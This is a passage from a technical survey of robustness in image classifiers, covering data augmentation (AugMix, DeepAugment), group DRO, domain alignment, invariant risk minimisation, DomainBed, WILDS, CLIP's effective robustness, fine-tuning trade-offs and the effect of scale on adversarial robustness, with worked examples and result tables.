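$$\ell(f_\theta(x),y)+\frac{\lambda}{3}\big[\mathrm{KL}(p\|M)+\mathrm{KL}(p_1\|M)+\mathrm{KL}(p_2\|M)\big] .$$

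The second term penalises disagreement between the predictions, much like the stability term in TRADES, but the changes to the input are random rather than adversarial. Suppose there are two classes and $\lambda = 1$. If the network gives the correct class probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 on the three versions, the penalty is 0.02. With probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, it rises to 0.25.

AugMix follows the ImageNet-C protocol by excluding operations that overlap with the test corruptions, including contrast and brightness changes and all noise and blur. On CIFAR-10-C, which has the same 15 corruptions, it lowered the error of a WideResNet from 26.9% to 11.2% without raising clean error. Random chains alone lowered the error to 17.0%, chains with the disagreement penalty to 14.7%, and blending without the penalty to 13.1%, so both blending and the penalty contribute. On ImageNet-C, AugMix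 reduced the mCE of a ResNet-50 from 80.6 to 68.4.

DeepAugment, introduced in *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Basart et al., 2020), distorts training images with other neural networks. It passes each image through a network that normally compresses images or raises their resolution, but damages the network, for example by setting some of its weights to zero or reversing their signs. The output usually still shows the same object, but with strange textures and colours. The classifier trains on both the clean and distorted images. Distortions from an untrained network with random weights worked about as well, so the distortions don't need to be realistic.

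In the DeepAugment paper, the method lowered the mCE of a ResNet-50 from 76.7 to 60.4, and adding AugMix lowered it further to 53.6. The AugMix paper reports a baseline mCE of 80.6 for a ResNet-50 with the same 23.9% clean error, so it is safest to compare mCE within one paper.

Some of the gains extend to images without artificial corruption. On 1,000 blurry photographs from Flickr, the two methods together reduced error from 58.7% to 51.7%. On ImageNet-R, a set of 30,000 paintings, toys, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects, they reduced it from 63.9% to 53.2%. These results contradict *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020), which concluded from other test sets that methods such as data augmentation do little for natural shifts.

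### Do the gains reach unfamiliar corruptions?

One explanation for the conflict is that augmentation helps only with shifts that resemble it. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, showed that augmentations can resemble the test corruptions even when those corruptions are left out of training. For instance, overlaying slightly shifted copies of an image looks much like motion blur. In their experiment, augmentations of this kind improved accuracy on motion blur even though none included it, while colour changes did not help.

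They measured resemblance with the features of a trained network. Let $\phi(t)$ be the average change that a transformation $t$ makes to these features. The distance from an augmentation method to a corruption is

$$d=\min_{a}\big\|\phi(a)-\mathbb{E}_{c}[\phi(c)]\big\| ,$$

where $a$ ranges over a large sample of augmentations and $c$ over random examples of the corruption. The minimum makes sense because a network can learn from rare examples, so a few similar augmentations may be enough. Across 512 combinations of simple augmentations, a smaller distance went with a lower error, with a rank correlation above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions.

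Mintun and colleagues then built 30 new corruptions and selected the ten that were least like those in ImageNet-C. They set the severities so that a network with only default augmentation would do about equally badly on both sets. The error rates of ResNet-50s, without division by AlexNet's, were:

| Training | ImageNet-C | Dissimilar corruptions | Gain over default, old and new |
|---|---|---|---|
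| Default | 58.1% | 57.7% | – |
| Patches of Gaussian noise | 49.3% | 56.6% | 8.8 and 1.1 points |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 8.9 and 5.3 points |
| DeepAugment | 46.6% | 51.0% | 11.5 and 6.7 points |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | 17.1 and 9.4 points |

AugMix and DeepAugment kept a little over half of their gains, while training on patches of noise lost nearly all of its gain. These figures are averages, and the gains varied widely between corruptions. Combining DeepAugment with AugMix lowered error by 31 points on one new corruption, a single-frequency noise pattern, but by only about two points on another, inverse sparkles. Broad augmentation therefore helps with some unfamiliar corruptions, but less than a good ImageNet-C score suggests.

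Newer research, such as *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (2025), reports results on both the original corruptions and the dissimilar ones. *CNS-Bench* (2025), another new test, uses a diffusion model to gradually increase a change to an image while keeping the object's shape, so researchers can see how severe the change must be before a classifier fails.

Networks trained on images from the web have already been exposed to noise and blur. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) easily found images in LAION, a large collection of web images, that resemble the ImageNet-C corruptions. They designed six distortions that are rare online, such as rebuilding a picture as a mosaic of other pictures or covering it with patches from them, and applied them to ImageNet photographs sorted into 16 broad classes. A ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet, with a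 recipe that included strong augmentation, classified 19.9% of the distorted images correctly. Two DenseNets with lower accuracy on undistorted images did about as well (19.2% and 20.0%). Guessing would give 6.25%, and people averaged 47.0%.

The main results of Li and colleagues include no network trained with AugMix or DeepAugment, so they don't show how much either would help. Training on the right distortions does help, since fine-tuning a large vision transformer on the six distortions raised its average accuracy on them from 57% to 88%. But the test is meant to measure how well a network handles distortions nobody has seen, and preparing for those is much harder.

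### Learning the change from examples

Some shifts are hard to program but easy to photograph. Robey, Hassani and Pappas (2020), in *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning*, train a generator $G(x,\delta)$ that adds a natural change, such as snow, to an image $x$. Here $\delta$ is a short list of numbers that controls how the change looks, and $\Delta$ is the range of values it can take. The generator learns from two sets of images, for example street signs in clear weather and street signs in snow. The sets need no labels and don't have to show the same signs. The classifier then minimises

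$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\ell\big(f_\theta(G(x,\delta)),y\big)\Big] .$$

This is the adversarial training problem with $G(x,\delta)$ in place of $x+\delta$. One version follows the gradient to find the worst $\delta$, as PGD does. A second draws several values of $\delta$ at random and trains on the ones with the highest loss, and a third trains on all the random draws.

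On a dataset of street signs, Robey and colleagues trained the generator on clear images and images with a mild version of each change. They trained the classifier on labelled clear images and tested it on the most severe version of each change. It correctly classified 70.1% of signs in heavy haze, compared with 47.5% for a network with ordinary training, even though that network had also trained on labelled images with mild haze. In heavy snow, the figures were 70.7% and 60.9%.

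Robey and colleagues also trained generators on ten ImageNet classes and used them to train classifiers for 50 other classes. On the brightness corruption from ImageNet-C, this raised accuracy from 26.9% with ordinary training to 53.0%. On fog it raised accuracy from 8.7% to 24.6%, but AugMix reached 29.1% without any examples of fog. For brightness, contrast and snow, they report AugMix accuracies of about 1% or less. Something probably went wrong with this baseline, because guessing among 50 classes would give 2% and AugMix lowered the error on all three corruptions in its own paper, so the comparison with ordinary training is more informative.

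The method needs pictures of the shift, or at least of a mild version of it, before the network is deployed, so it can't prepare a network for an unforeseen change. It also depends on how well the generator imitates the real change, as do the certificates of Wu and colleagues for sheared digits and fog.

### Known groups

Sometimes the training data already contain the difficult cases, but too few of them to affect the average loss much. Suppose that 95% of photographs of cows show them on grass and 5% show them on beaches. One network misclassifies 2% of the first group and 40% of the second, and another misclassifies 6% and 12%. Their average error rates are

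$$0.95\times 2\%+0.05\times 40\%=3.9\%,\qquad 0.95\times 6\%+0.05\times 12\%=6.3\% .$$

Ordinary training prefers the first network. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) minimises the loss on the worst group instead:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{g}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}\,[\ell(f_\theta(x),y)] ,$$

where $P_g$ is the distribution of group $g$. This objective prefers the second network, because it cuts the worst group's error from 40% to 12%. The better choice in use depends on how common beach photographs become. Above a share of 12.5%, the second network also has the lower average error, and if half the photographs show beaches, the averages are 21% and 9%.

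In practice, training can keep a weight for each group and raise the weights of groups with high losses after every batch. However, large networks can fit every training example, which brings the training loss close to zero in all groups, including the worst one, so the new objective hardly changes the solution. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, found that group DRO failed for this reason without further changes. It worked once they stopped training early or used an unusually strong penalty on large network weights, either of which prevents the network from fitting every example. Accuracy on the worst group then rose by 10 to 40 percentage points on two image tasks and one language task, while average accuracy stayed high.

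Group DRO needs group labels, and it only covers mixtures of the labeled groups. If none of them contains cows in snow, a low error on cows on beaches doesn't guarantee a low error on cows in snow. The method can also focus on the wrong group. If many images in one group have incorrect labels, that group's loss stays high whatever the network learns, so training keeps giving it more weight at the expense of the others.

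### Aligning features across domains

In domain generalisation, the training data come from several sources, called domains, and the network has to work on a new one. Feature alignment methods try to make the network's internal features look the same in every domain, so that the final classifier cannot rely on signs of which domain an image came from.

CORAL, short for correlation alignment, does this by comparing how the features vary together. If $C_1$ and $C_2$ are the covariance matrices of $d$ features in two domains, CORAL adds the penalty

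$$\frac{1}{4d^2}\,\|C_1-C_2\|_F^2 ,$$

which is proportional to the sum of the squared differences between their entries. Domain-adversarial training uses a second network, which tries to identify the domain from the features. The main network learns to classify the images and, at the same time, to make the second network fail. Despite its name, the method perturbs no images.

Alignment relies on the differences between domains being irrelevant to the label, so it can do harm when label frequencies differ. Suppose half of the patients at one hospital have pneumonia but only 10% of those at another do. If the features have exactly the same distribution in both hospitals, the classifier must diagnose pneumonia equally often in both. If it diagnoses 30% of patients with pneumonia, it misdiagnoses at least 20% in each hospital. At any other rate, the two hospitals' minimum error rates still add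 up to at least 40%, so perfect alignment forces an average error of at least 20% across the two hospitals.

### Invariant risk minimisation

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) allows the features to have different distributions, but asks for features on which the same classifier is optimal in every domain. Its practical version tests this by multiplying the network's scores by a number $w$. If changing $w$ slightly from 1 would lower the loss in some domain, the classifier isn't optimal there. The objective is

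$$\min_\theta\;\sum_{e}\bigg[R^e(f_\theta)+\lambda\Big(\frac{d}{dw}R^e(w f_\theta)\Big|_{w=1}\Big)^{2}\bigg] ,$$

where $R^e$ is the average loss in domain $e$ and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

Take labels of $+1$ and $-1$ with a squared-error loss. An object's colour indicates the correct label for 90% of examples in domain 1 and 80% in domain 2, while its shape does so for 85% in both. Compare two predictors that output $+0.7$ or $-0.7$, one according to colour and the other according to shape:

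| Feature | Loss, domain 1 | Loss, domain 2 | Average loss | Slopes in $w$ | Penalty before $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.37 | 0.65 | 0.51 | −0.14, 0.14 | 0.039 |
| Shape | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0, 0 | 0 |

The average losses are equal, so ordinary training does not favour either predictor. The penalty favours the shape predictor, because the colour predictor should be more confident in domain 1 and less confident in domain 2. In a new domain where colour indicates the correct label only 10% of the time, the colour predictor's loss rises to 2.61. The shape predictor's loss stays at 0.51 if shape is as reliable as before.

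*Conditional entropy minimization principle for learning domain invariant representation features* (2022) points out that the method assumes such an invariant pattern exists. The training domains must also differ enough to expose the misleading feature. If colour had predicted the label correctly 90% of the time in both domains, the penalty would not have discouraged the model from using it.

Even with suitable domains, a network can have a small penalty without having learned the invariant pattern. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) constructs a predictor that ignores the misleading features on nearly all training inputs but uses them on rare ones. The penalty stays close to zero because rare inputs contribute little to it. If those inputs are common in a new domain, the predictor will rely on the misleading features there.

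A related method, VREx, penalises differences in loss between domains, which can go wrong under covariate shift. If one hospital has sharp X-rays and another has many blurred ones, even a classifier that uses only the right signs of disease will make more mistakes at the second, and VREx will penalise it for the difference. *Weighted Risk Invariance* (2024) gives a case where VREx fails to learn the invariant classifier for this reason, and proposes reweighting the examples before comparing the losses. The reweighting needs some overlap between domains in the features that matter, since no weights can make two sets of images comparable if they have nothing in common.

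### The DomainBed comparison

In 2020 it was unclear whether these specialised methods were better than ordinary training, because papers used different datasets, networks and ways of choosing settings. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, built a common test called DomainBed, with seven datasets and nine baseline algorithms. Ordinary training on the pooled data, when carefully implemented, matched the best methods across all the datasets.

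A central difficulty is model selection, or choosing settings such as the learning rate and the strength of a penalty. The designer has no data from the new domain, so the settings have to come from something else. DomainBed compares three ways of choosing them:

- **Training-domain validation** uses held-out images from the training domains. This favours settings that suit the familiar domains, which may not suit the new one.
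- **Leaving one domain out** trains without each domain in turn and tests on it. This imitates the real task, but each network has fewer domains to learn from.
- **Test-domain validation** uses images from the new domain. It shows what a method could achieve with ideal settings, but in real use those images wouldn't be available.

Specialised methods usually have more settings to choose, and a poor choice can cancel their advantage. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a domain generalisation algorithm is incomplete without a rule for model selection.

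DomainBed made comparisons fairer, but its results have limits. *Discovery of New Multi-Level Features for Domain Generalization via Knowledge Corruption* (2021) used DomainBed to compare a new method with 18 others, and reports that the published code and random seeds did not produce the same settings as the published results. Like DomainBed, the study started from a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, so much of the robustness may come from pre-training, before any specialised method is applied.

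The choice of datasets matters too. PACS, a standard dataset for domain generalisation, contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. Invariant risk minimisation addresses features whose relation to the label changes between domains, such as colour in the example above, but a change of artistic style does not necessarily involve such features. A tie on such data shows that the method is a poor default, but not whether it helps when its assumption holds.

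### Shifts recorded in practice

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa et al., 2020) assembles datasets in which the shifts come from real applications. In one, a network learns to detect tumours in tissue slides from some hospitals and is tested on slides from another. Another uses wildlife photographs from automatic cameras, with new camera locations in the test set. Networks trained in the ordinary way did substantially worse on the shifted data in every dataset, and existing methods, including CORAL, invariant risk minimisation and group DRO, generally failed to close the gap. Group DRO did help on a dataset of online comments, where the aim was to detect toxic comments equally well whichever demographic groups they mention. The groups in that dataset were known and present in the training data, as group DRO assumes.

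Data augmentation has a similarly mixed record on real shifts. For *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues trained networks to recognise 20 types of business from Google StreetView pictures of shopfronts. The training pictures came from the United States, Canada and Mexico in 2019, all from a new camera system. Each test set changed only one of these conditions, with these error rates:

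| Training | No change | Older camera | Pictures from 2017 | France |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 27.2% | 28.6% | 27.7% | 56.7% |
| AugMix | 26.6% | 28.0% | 26.5% | 55.4% |
| DeepAugment | 30.5% | 31.2% | 30.2% | 59.1% |

The older camera and the earlier year made little difference, but in France the error roughly doubled for every method. DeepAugment, the best single method on ImageNet-C, was worse than ordinary training in every comparison. French shopfronts and buildings look noticeably different from North American ones, and distorting the textures and colours of North American images does not reproduce those differences.

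## Does pre-training on large datasets make networks robust?

The specialised training methods did little to improve robustness to most real shifts, but changing the training data has worked better. Networks pre-trained on hundreds of millions of varied images lose much less accuracy on natural shifts than networks trained on ImageNet alone, although fine-tuning can undo part of the gain. There is little evidence that more data alone protects a network against adversarial perturbations.

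### Accuracy on the line

A network's accuracy on a shifted test set is often easy to predict from its accuracy on the original one. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) compared the two accuracies for more than 3,000 models, and on many shifts the models lay close to a single line. Across 219 models, a straight line accounted for 99.6% of the variation in accuracy on ImageNet-V2, a test set that Recht and colleagues collected by following the original ImageNet procedure as closely as they could. For satellite photographs taken in later years, the figure was 98.4%.

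On CIFAR-10, older methods such as nearest neighbours followed the same line as deep networks. Training a network for longer, or on more images from the same source, moved it along the line but not above it.

The line is straight only after a change of scale, such as replacing each accuracy $a$ with $\Phi^{-1}(a)$, the function that also appears in randomised smoothing. Miller and colleagues explain the pattern with a simple model. Labels $y$ are $+1$ or $-1$, and inputs are Gaussian with centre $y\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction. A linear classifier that predicts the sign of $\theta\cdot x$ then has accuracy $\Phi\big(\theta\cdot\mu/(\sigma\|\theta\|)\big)$. The shift multiplies $\mu$ by $\alpha$ and $\sigma$ by $\gamma$, and adds $\beta\Delta$ to $\mu$, where $\Delta$ is a random direction. The new accuracy is

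$$\Phi\left(\frac{\alpha\,\theta\cdot\mu+\beta\,\theta\cdot\Delta}{\gamma\sigma\|\theta\|}\right).$$

In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to any $\theta$ chosen without knowledge of it. The term with $\Delta$ therefore nearly vanishes, which leaves a line with slope $\alpha/\gamma$:

$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{shifted}})\approx\frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{original}}) .$$

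With a slope of 0.7, a classifier with 90% accuracy falls to about 82%, and one with 95% falls to about 88%. The proof covers only linear classifiers on artificial data, but it suggests when the pattern should break down. An attacker chooses $\Delta$ based on the classifier, so the term no longer vanishes. Pre-training data may also contain information about $\Delta$, which could put a network above the line.

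Under some shifts, the networks' accuracies do not fall on a line. In the tumour-detection data from *WILDS*, networks that were 95% accurate on slides from hospitals in the training data ranged from about 50% (chance) to 95% accurate on slides from a new hospital. The correlation was also weak in one version of the wildlife camera data. When Miller and colleagues added Gaussian noise to CIFAR-10 images, the line accounted for only 44% of the variation. This rose to 93% when they gave the noise the same covariance as the images, as their model predicts.

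Plotting accuracy on ImageNet-A against accuracy on ImageNet gives a bent line because ImageNet-A's designers kept only photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified. Networks less accurate than ResNet-50 on ImageNet therefore score close to chance on ImageNet-A. Above ResNet-50's accuracy, each further percentage point on ImageNet comes with at least eight on ImageNet-A.

### Effective robustness

If better networks do better everywhere, higher accuracy on a shifted test set doesn't show that a method has made a network more robust. Taori and colleagues, in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, therefore proposed measuring a network's height above the line. If $\beta(a)$ is the shifted accuracy that the line predicts for a network with original accuracy $a$, its effective robustness is

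$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f)-\beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{original}}(f)\big) .$$

A method could raise this number merely by lowering accuracy on the original test set, so they also ask whether shifted accuracy itself rises.

Few of their 204 networks passed both tests, and the clearest exceptions had trained on far more data than the rest. Their gains in robustness were still small and uneven. A network pre-trained on a billion Instagram images had an effective robustness of 1.5 points on ImageNet-V2, while one trained on 300 million images collected by Google had −0.2 points. Effective robustness also helps settle the dispute over data augmentation. DeepAugment combined with AugMix gave a ResNet-50 about 10 points of effective robustness on ImageNet-R, which includes paintings and sculptures, but none on ImageNet-V2.

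### CLIP

A much larger gain came from CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained on 400 million images from the web with their accompanying text. CLIP has an image encoder $f$ and a text encoder $g$, which both produce vectors of the same length. Training makes the vector of each image similar to that of its own caption and dissimilar to those of the other captions in the batch. To classify a new image $x$, the user writes a short description $t_k$ of every class, such as "an image of a lion", and picks the closest:

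$$\hat y=\arg\max_k\;\cos\big(f(x),\,g(t_k)\big) .$$

Zero-shot classification uses no labelled training images for the task. On seven natural distribution shifts, zero-shot CLIP models closed up to 75% of the gap between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy under shift.

Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP*, provide the figures for a worked example. They averaged accuracy over five shifted test sets: ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-A, a set of sketches, and ObjectNet, which shows objects in a variety of scenes. For networks trained only on ImageNet, they fitted the line

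$$\mathrm{logit}(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{shifted}})=0.76\,\mathrm{logit}(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{ImageNet}})-1.49,\qquad \mathrm{logit}(a)=\ln\frac{a}{1-a} .$$

OpenAI's CLIP with the ViT-L/14 image encoder, a large vision transformer, has 75% accuracy on ImageNet and 72% on the shifted sets. Its effective robustness follows in three steps:

1. The logit of 0.75 is $\ln 3 = 1.10$.
2. The line gives $0.76\times 1.10-1.49=-0.66$, which corresponds to an accuracy of 34%.
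3. The effective robustness is 72 − 34 = 38 points.

### Why is CLIP robust?

CLIP differs from an ordinary classifier in its training images, its use of captions and its loss function. Fang and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, separated the images from the rest by training CLIP models on ImageNet photographs with their original web text. These models followed roughly the same line as ordinary classifiers trained on the same photographs. Crabbé and colleagues' accuracies for ResNet-50 image encoders show the same pattern. Effective robustness here comes from the line above:

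| Training data | ImageNet | Shifted sets | Line predicts | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet with class labels | 70% | 30% | 30% | 0 points |
| ImageNet with web text | 28% | 10% | 10% | 0 points |
| YFCC-15M, with web text | 32% | 18% | 11% | 7 points |
| CC-12M, with web text | 36% | 27% | 13% | 14 points |
| OpenAI's 400 million pairs | 60% | 44% | 23% | 21 points |

Captions brought no effective robustness when the photographs came from ImageNet. The number of images doesn't explain the differences either, since CC-12M is smaller than YFCC-15M but gave twice the gain. Taori and colleagues had already found that removing up to 31 of every 32 ImageNet training images lowers accuracy without changing effective robustness. The variety of images therefore seems to matter more than their number. *Caption supervision enables robust learners* (2022) argues, however, that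 captions can help even an ordinary classifier that takes its labels from class names in the text.

The size of CLIP's advantage also depends on which dataset is used to measure original accuracy. ImageNet is the training distribution for an ordinary ImageNet classifier but already a shifted test set for CLIP. Crabbé and colleagues cite work by Shi and colleagues that used YFCC-15M instead of ImageNet for this measurement and found that none of the models, including CLIP, was much more robust than the others. CLIP is more accurate on the five shifted sets than ImageNet classifiers with the same ImageNet accuracy, but it doesn't necessarily lose less accuracy when tested outside its own training distribution.

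### Were the test images in the training data?

CLIP was trained on 400 million images, which may have included the test images. Radford and colleagues searched the training data for near-duplicates of the images in 35 test datasets, and found them for a median of 2.2% of the images in each dataset. Removing those images from the test sets rarely changed accuracy by more than 0.1 percentage points. The largest change was 0.6 points, on a set of bird photographs in which 12.1% of the images had duplicates. ObjectNet had no duplicates because its photographs are more recent than CLIP's training data.

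Removing the duplicates before training would be a cleaner test, but it would require retraining CLIP for every new test set. Radford and colleagues cite Kolesnikov and colleagues, who compared the two approaches for an earlier large network and found little difference. The search may also have missed some duplicates, because nobody could check its results across the whole training set.

CLIP may do well on shifted test sets because its training data contains similar images, even without exact copies. The web is full of sketches, for example, while ImageNet consists mostly of photographs. Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested this explanation in 2023 by retraining CLIP on reduced versions of the LAION collection. They removed images that resembled the shifted test sets until the closest remaining ones were no more similar to the test images than the closest ones in ImageNet's training set. Accuracy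 fell on some of the test sets but stayed high overall, so close resemblance explains only part of CLIP's advantage.

CLIP does badly on images unlike anything in its training data. Radford and colleagues found almost no images in that data resembling MNIST's handwritten digits, and zero-shot CLIP classified only 88% of the digits correctly, fewer than logistic regression on the raw pixels. They concluded that CLIP does little to solve the underlying problem of poor generalization to unfamiliar images, and instead relies on a training set so varied that most inputs will be familiar. Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2026) still describe CLIP and similar models as highly sensitive to changes in background and texture. In *Fair Context Learning for Evidence-Balanced Test-Time Adaptation in Vision-Language Models*, they try to correct this by adapting the model to each test image.

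### How fine-tuning loses robustness

Zero-shot CLIP is less accurate on ImageNet than the best networks trained for it, so designers often fine-tune it, which means continuing to train it on labelled images from the task. Crabbé and colleagues did this for four versions of CLIP with a ViT-L/14 encoder. The table shows accuracy on ImageNet and the average over the five shifted sets, with effective robustness (ER) calculated from the same line:

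| Pre-training data | Zero-shot: ImageNet / shifted | ER | Fine-tuned: ImageNet / shifted | ER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 75% / 72% | 38 | 85% / 67% | 21 |
| LAION-400M | 73% / 64% | 32 | 84% / 64% | 20 |
| LAION-2B | 74% / 66% | 33 | 84% / 66% | 22 |
| DataComp | 79% / 76% | 38 | 85% / 71% | 25 |

Fine-tuning raised ImageNet accuracy by 6 to 11 points but never raised average accuracy on the shifted sets. The fine-tuned models are still far above the line, so they do much better under shift than ordinary ImageNet classifiers.

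One cause is distortion of the pre-trained features, which a small linear network can illustrate. The network computes one feature, $h=b_1x_1+b_2x_2$, and multiplies it by a last-layer weight $v$. The correct output is $x_1+x_2$. Pre-training has found good features, $b_1=b_2=1$, but the last layer is new and starts at $v=0.2$. The input $x_2$ is always zero in the fine-tuning data but not in the shifted data.

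Gradient descent with very small steps now changes $v$ and $b_1$ together until $vb_1=1$, ending at $v=0.79$ and $b_1=1.26$. The output is perfect on the fine-tuning data, but $b_2$ received no gradient and is still 1, so the network multiplies $x_2$ by 0.79 instead of 1. The last layer has adjusted to the distorted first feature weight and no longer fits the second.

Training the last layer first avoids the problem. With the features frozen, $v$ rises to 1, leaving no error for fine-tuning to correct. In a real network some error remains, but the later changes to the features are smaller. Kumar and colleagues proposed this two-stage method in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022). Over ten datasets with distribution shifts, it was on average 10 points more accurate on the shifted data and 1 point more accurate on the original distribution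 than fine-tuning all the weights from the start.

Freezing the features doesn't entirely remove the problem, because the last layer can still learn patterns that hold only in the new data. Radford and colleagues trained only a new last layer for CLIP on ImageNet. Accuracy rose by 9.2 points to 85.4% on ImageNet, but fell by 4.7 points on ImageNet-R and 3.8 on ObjectNet. Accuracy rose clearly on only one of the seven shifted sets, ImageNet-V2, which most resembles ImageNet. Effective robustness shrank as they used more labelled images.

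Another remedy is to average the weights before and after fine-tuning:

$$\theta_{\text{mix}}=(1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{zero-shot}}+\lambda\,\theta_{\text{fine-tuned}} .$$

Averaging the weights of two networks trained separately from random weights would usually produce a useless network. A fine-tuned network starts from the zero-shot weights and tends to stay close enough to them that averages of the two also work well. *Robust Fine-Tuning of Zero-Shot Models* reported that averaging improved accuracy under shift by 4 to 6 points over earlier work, and ImageNet accuracy by 1.6 points. The result is a single network, so it takes no more compute to run than the original. The designer still has to choose the mixing coefficient $\lambda$, usually without any data from the future shift.

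Crabbé and colleagues found a possible warning sign of lost robustness that can be measured without shifted images. In most zero-shot CLIP models, a few units in the last layer of the image encoder have far larger activations than the rest. They measured this by kurtosis, which is 3 for a Gaussian distribution and higher when there are extreme values. Non-robust networks had values near 3. For CoCa, another model trained on images and text, fine-tuning lowered the kurtosis from 15.5 to 4.6 and effective robustness from 34 to 21 points. Both measures fell together as the researchers averaged more of the fine-tuned weights into the zero-shot weights. Nobody has shown that this correlation arises because the large activations cause the robustness.

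### Comparing fine-tuning methods

Many designers now fine-tune only a small share of a network's weights. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues, 2025) compared seven fine-tuning methods across 231 models, all starting from a vision transformer pre-trained on 14 million images. The methods included full fine-tuning, training only the last layer, BitFit (which changes only the constants added in each layer) and Compacter (which inserts small trainable modules between the existing ones).

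Li and colleagues tested the models repeatedly during training, using PGD with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 1/255. On Caltech-256, a set of photographs in about 256 classes, four of the methods reached roughly 90% clean accuracy within 1,000 updates. Robust accuracy rose to about 25% after 400 updates and then fell to about 10%. They propose that the networks first use their pre-trained features and later gain accuracy by learning non-robust features of the new data.

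To compare the methods, they plotted the best combinations of clean and robust accuracy that each one reached during training, and measured the area under the curve. A larger area is better:

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Caltech-256 | Birds | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BitFit | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Compacter | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
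| Last layer only | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

They recommend BitFit for simple tasks and Compacter for complex ones. BitFit has a large advantage on CIFAR-10, but Compacter leads by only 0.01 on each of the other three datasets, so the support for using it on complex tasks is weak. None of the methods produced a network that would count as robust by the standards of adversarial training, since the perturbation budget of 1/255 is an eighth of the usual one for CIFAR-10.

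To test distribution shift, the team fine-tuned on one style of image, such as clip art, and tested on others, such as photographs. Accuracy on the other styles rose with clean accuracy and then levelled off, without the steep fall seen under attack. Full fine-tuning did best, at 73% on average, and training only the last layer did worst, at 61%. In Kumar and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, training only the last layer was on average 7 points better under shift than full fine-tuning. The 2025 comparison takes each model's best result during training, which hides any later drop in accuracy. The studies also used different pre-trained networks and shifts, so neither ranking is safe to assume for a new task.

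### Does scale protect against attacks?

Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 vision models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. They tested the models on six kinds of image change: random shifts in colour and brightness, two types of geometric mask laid over the image, altered objects, the ImageNet-C corruptions, and the renditions of ImageNet-R. They measured the attack success rate, which is the share of images classified correctly before the change that the model gets wrong after it.

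Attacks succeeded 10.3% of the time against the best model, DINOv2-G, and close to 50% of the time against ResNet-50. DINOv2-G learned without labels from 142 million carefully selected images. The SigLIP models, which learn from images and text as CLIP does, trained on about 155 times as many images but did not quite match it.

Looking at data alone, a tenfold increase in training images lowered the success rate by 3.2 points. But the larger models had usually trained on more data, so this figure mixes two effects. A joint fit separates them:

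$$\text{success rate (\%)}=137.67-0.46\log_{10}(\text{images})-12.53\log_{10}(\text{weights}) .$$

By this estimate, ten times as many images lower the success rate by only half a point, while ten times as many weights lower it by 12.5 points. The separation of the two effects is uncertain because the 36 models also differ in architecture and data quality, but the estimate gives little support to the idea that the amount of data is the main factor.

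Although Zimmerli and colleagues call all six changes attacks, none involves a search for the perturbation that fools a particular network. By the definitions used here, they test distribution shift. Taori and colleagues' results provide a better test, because they ran PGD with small budgets, at most 2/255 for $\ell_\infty$ and 0.5 for $\ell_2$. Averaged over these attacks, the accuracies on ImageNet were:

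| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 24.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 21.2% |
| ResNeXt-101, pre-trained on a billion Instagram images | 85.4% | 24.1% |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained at 4/255 | 62.4% | about 60% |

Training on a billion extra images raised clean accuracy but left the network no more robust to these attacks than AlexNet, while adversarial training on ImageNet alone made networks much more robust. Extra data does improve robustness when it is used in adversarial training, as synthetic images did on CIFAR-10.

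Size alone does not reliably protect language models either. Zimmerli and colleagues cite 2025 work by Howe and colleagues in which larger models were not consistently more robust than smaller ones. For a model of fixed size, extra computation currently helps attackers more than defenders. But larger models benefit more from computation used for defence, so the advantage may eventually shift towards defenders.

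## Does batch normalisation make a network easier to attack?

Extra training data alone does little to protect a network against attacks. Some researchers have looked for a cause in the network's layers, and they mainly suspect batch normalisation (BN), a standard layer in convolutional image classifiers since 2015. After ordinary training, networks with BN are usually more accurate on clean images but less accurate under attack than the same networks without it, and researchers disagree about why.

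### How batch normalisation works

A convolutional layer produces many channels. Each channel is a grid of numbers showing how strongly one pattern appears at each position in the image. BN rescales every channel separately. If $x_1,\dots,x_M$ are a channel's values at all positions in all images of the current batch, BN computes

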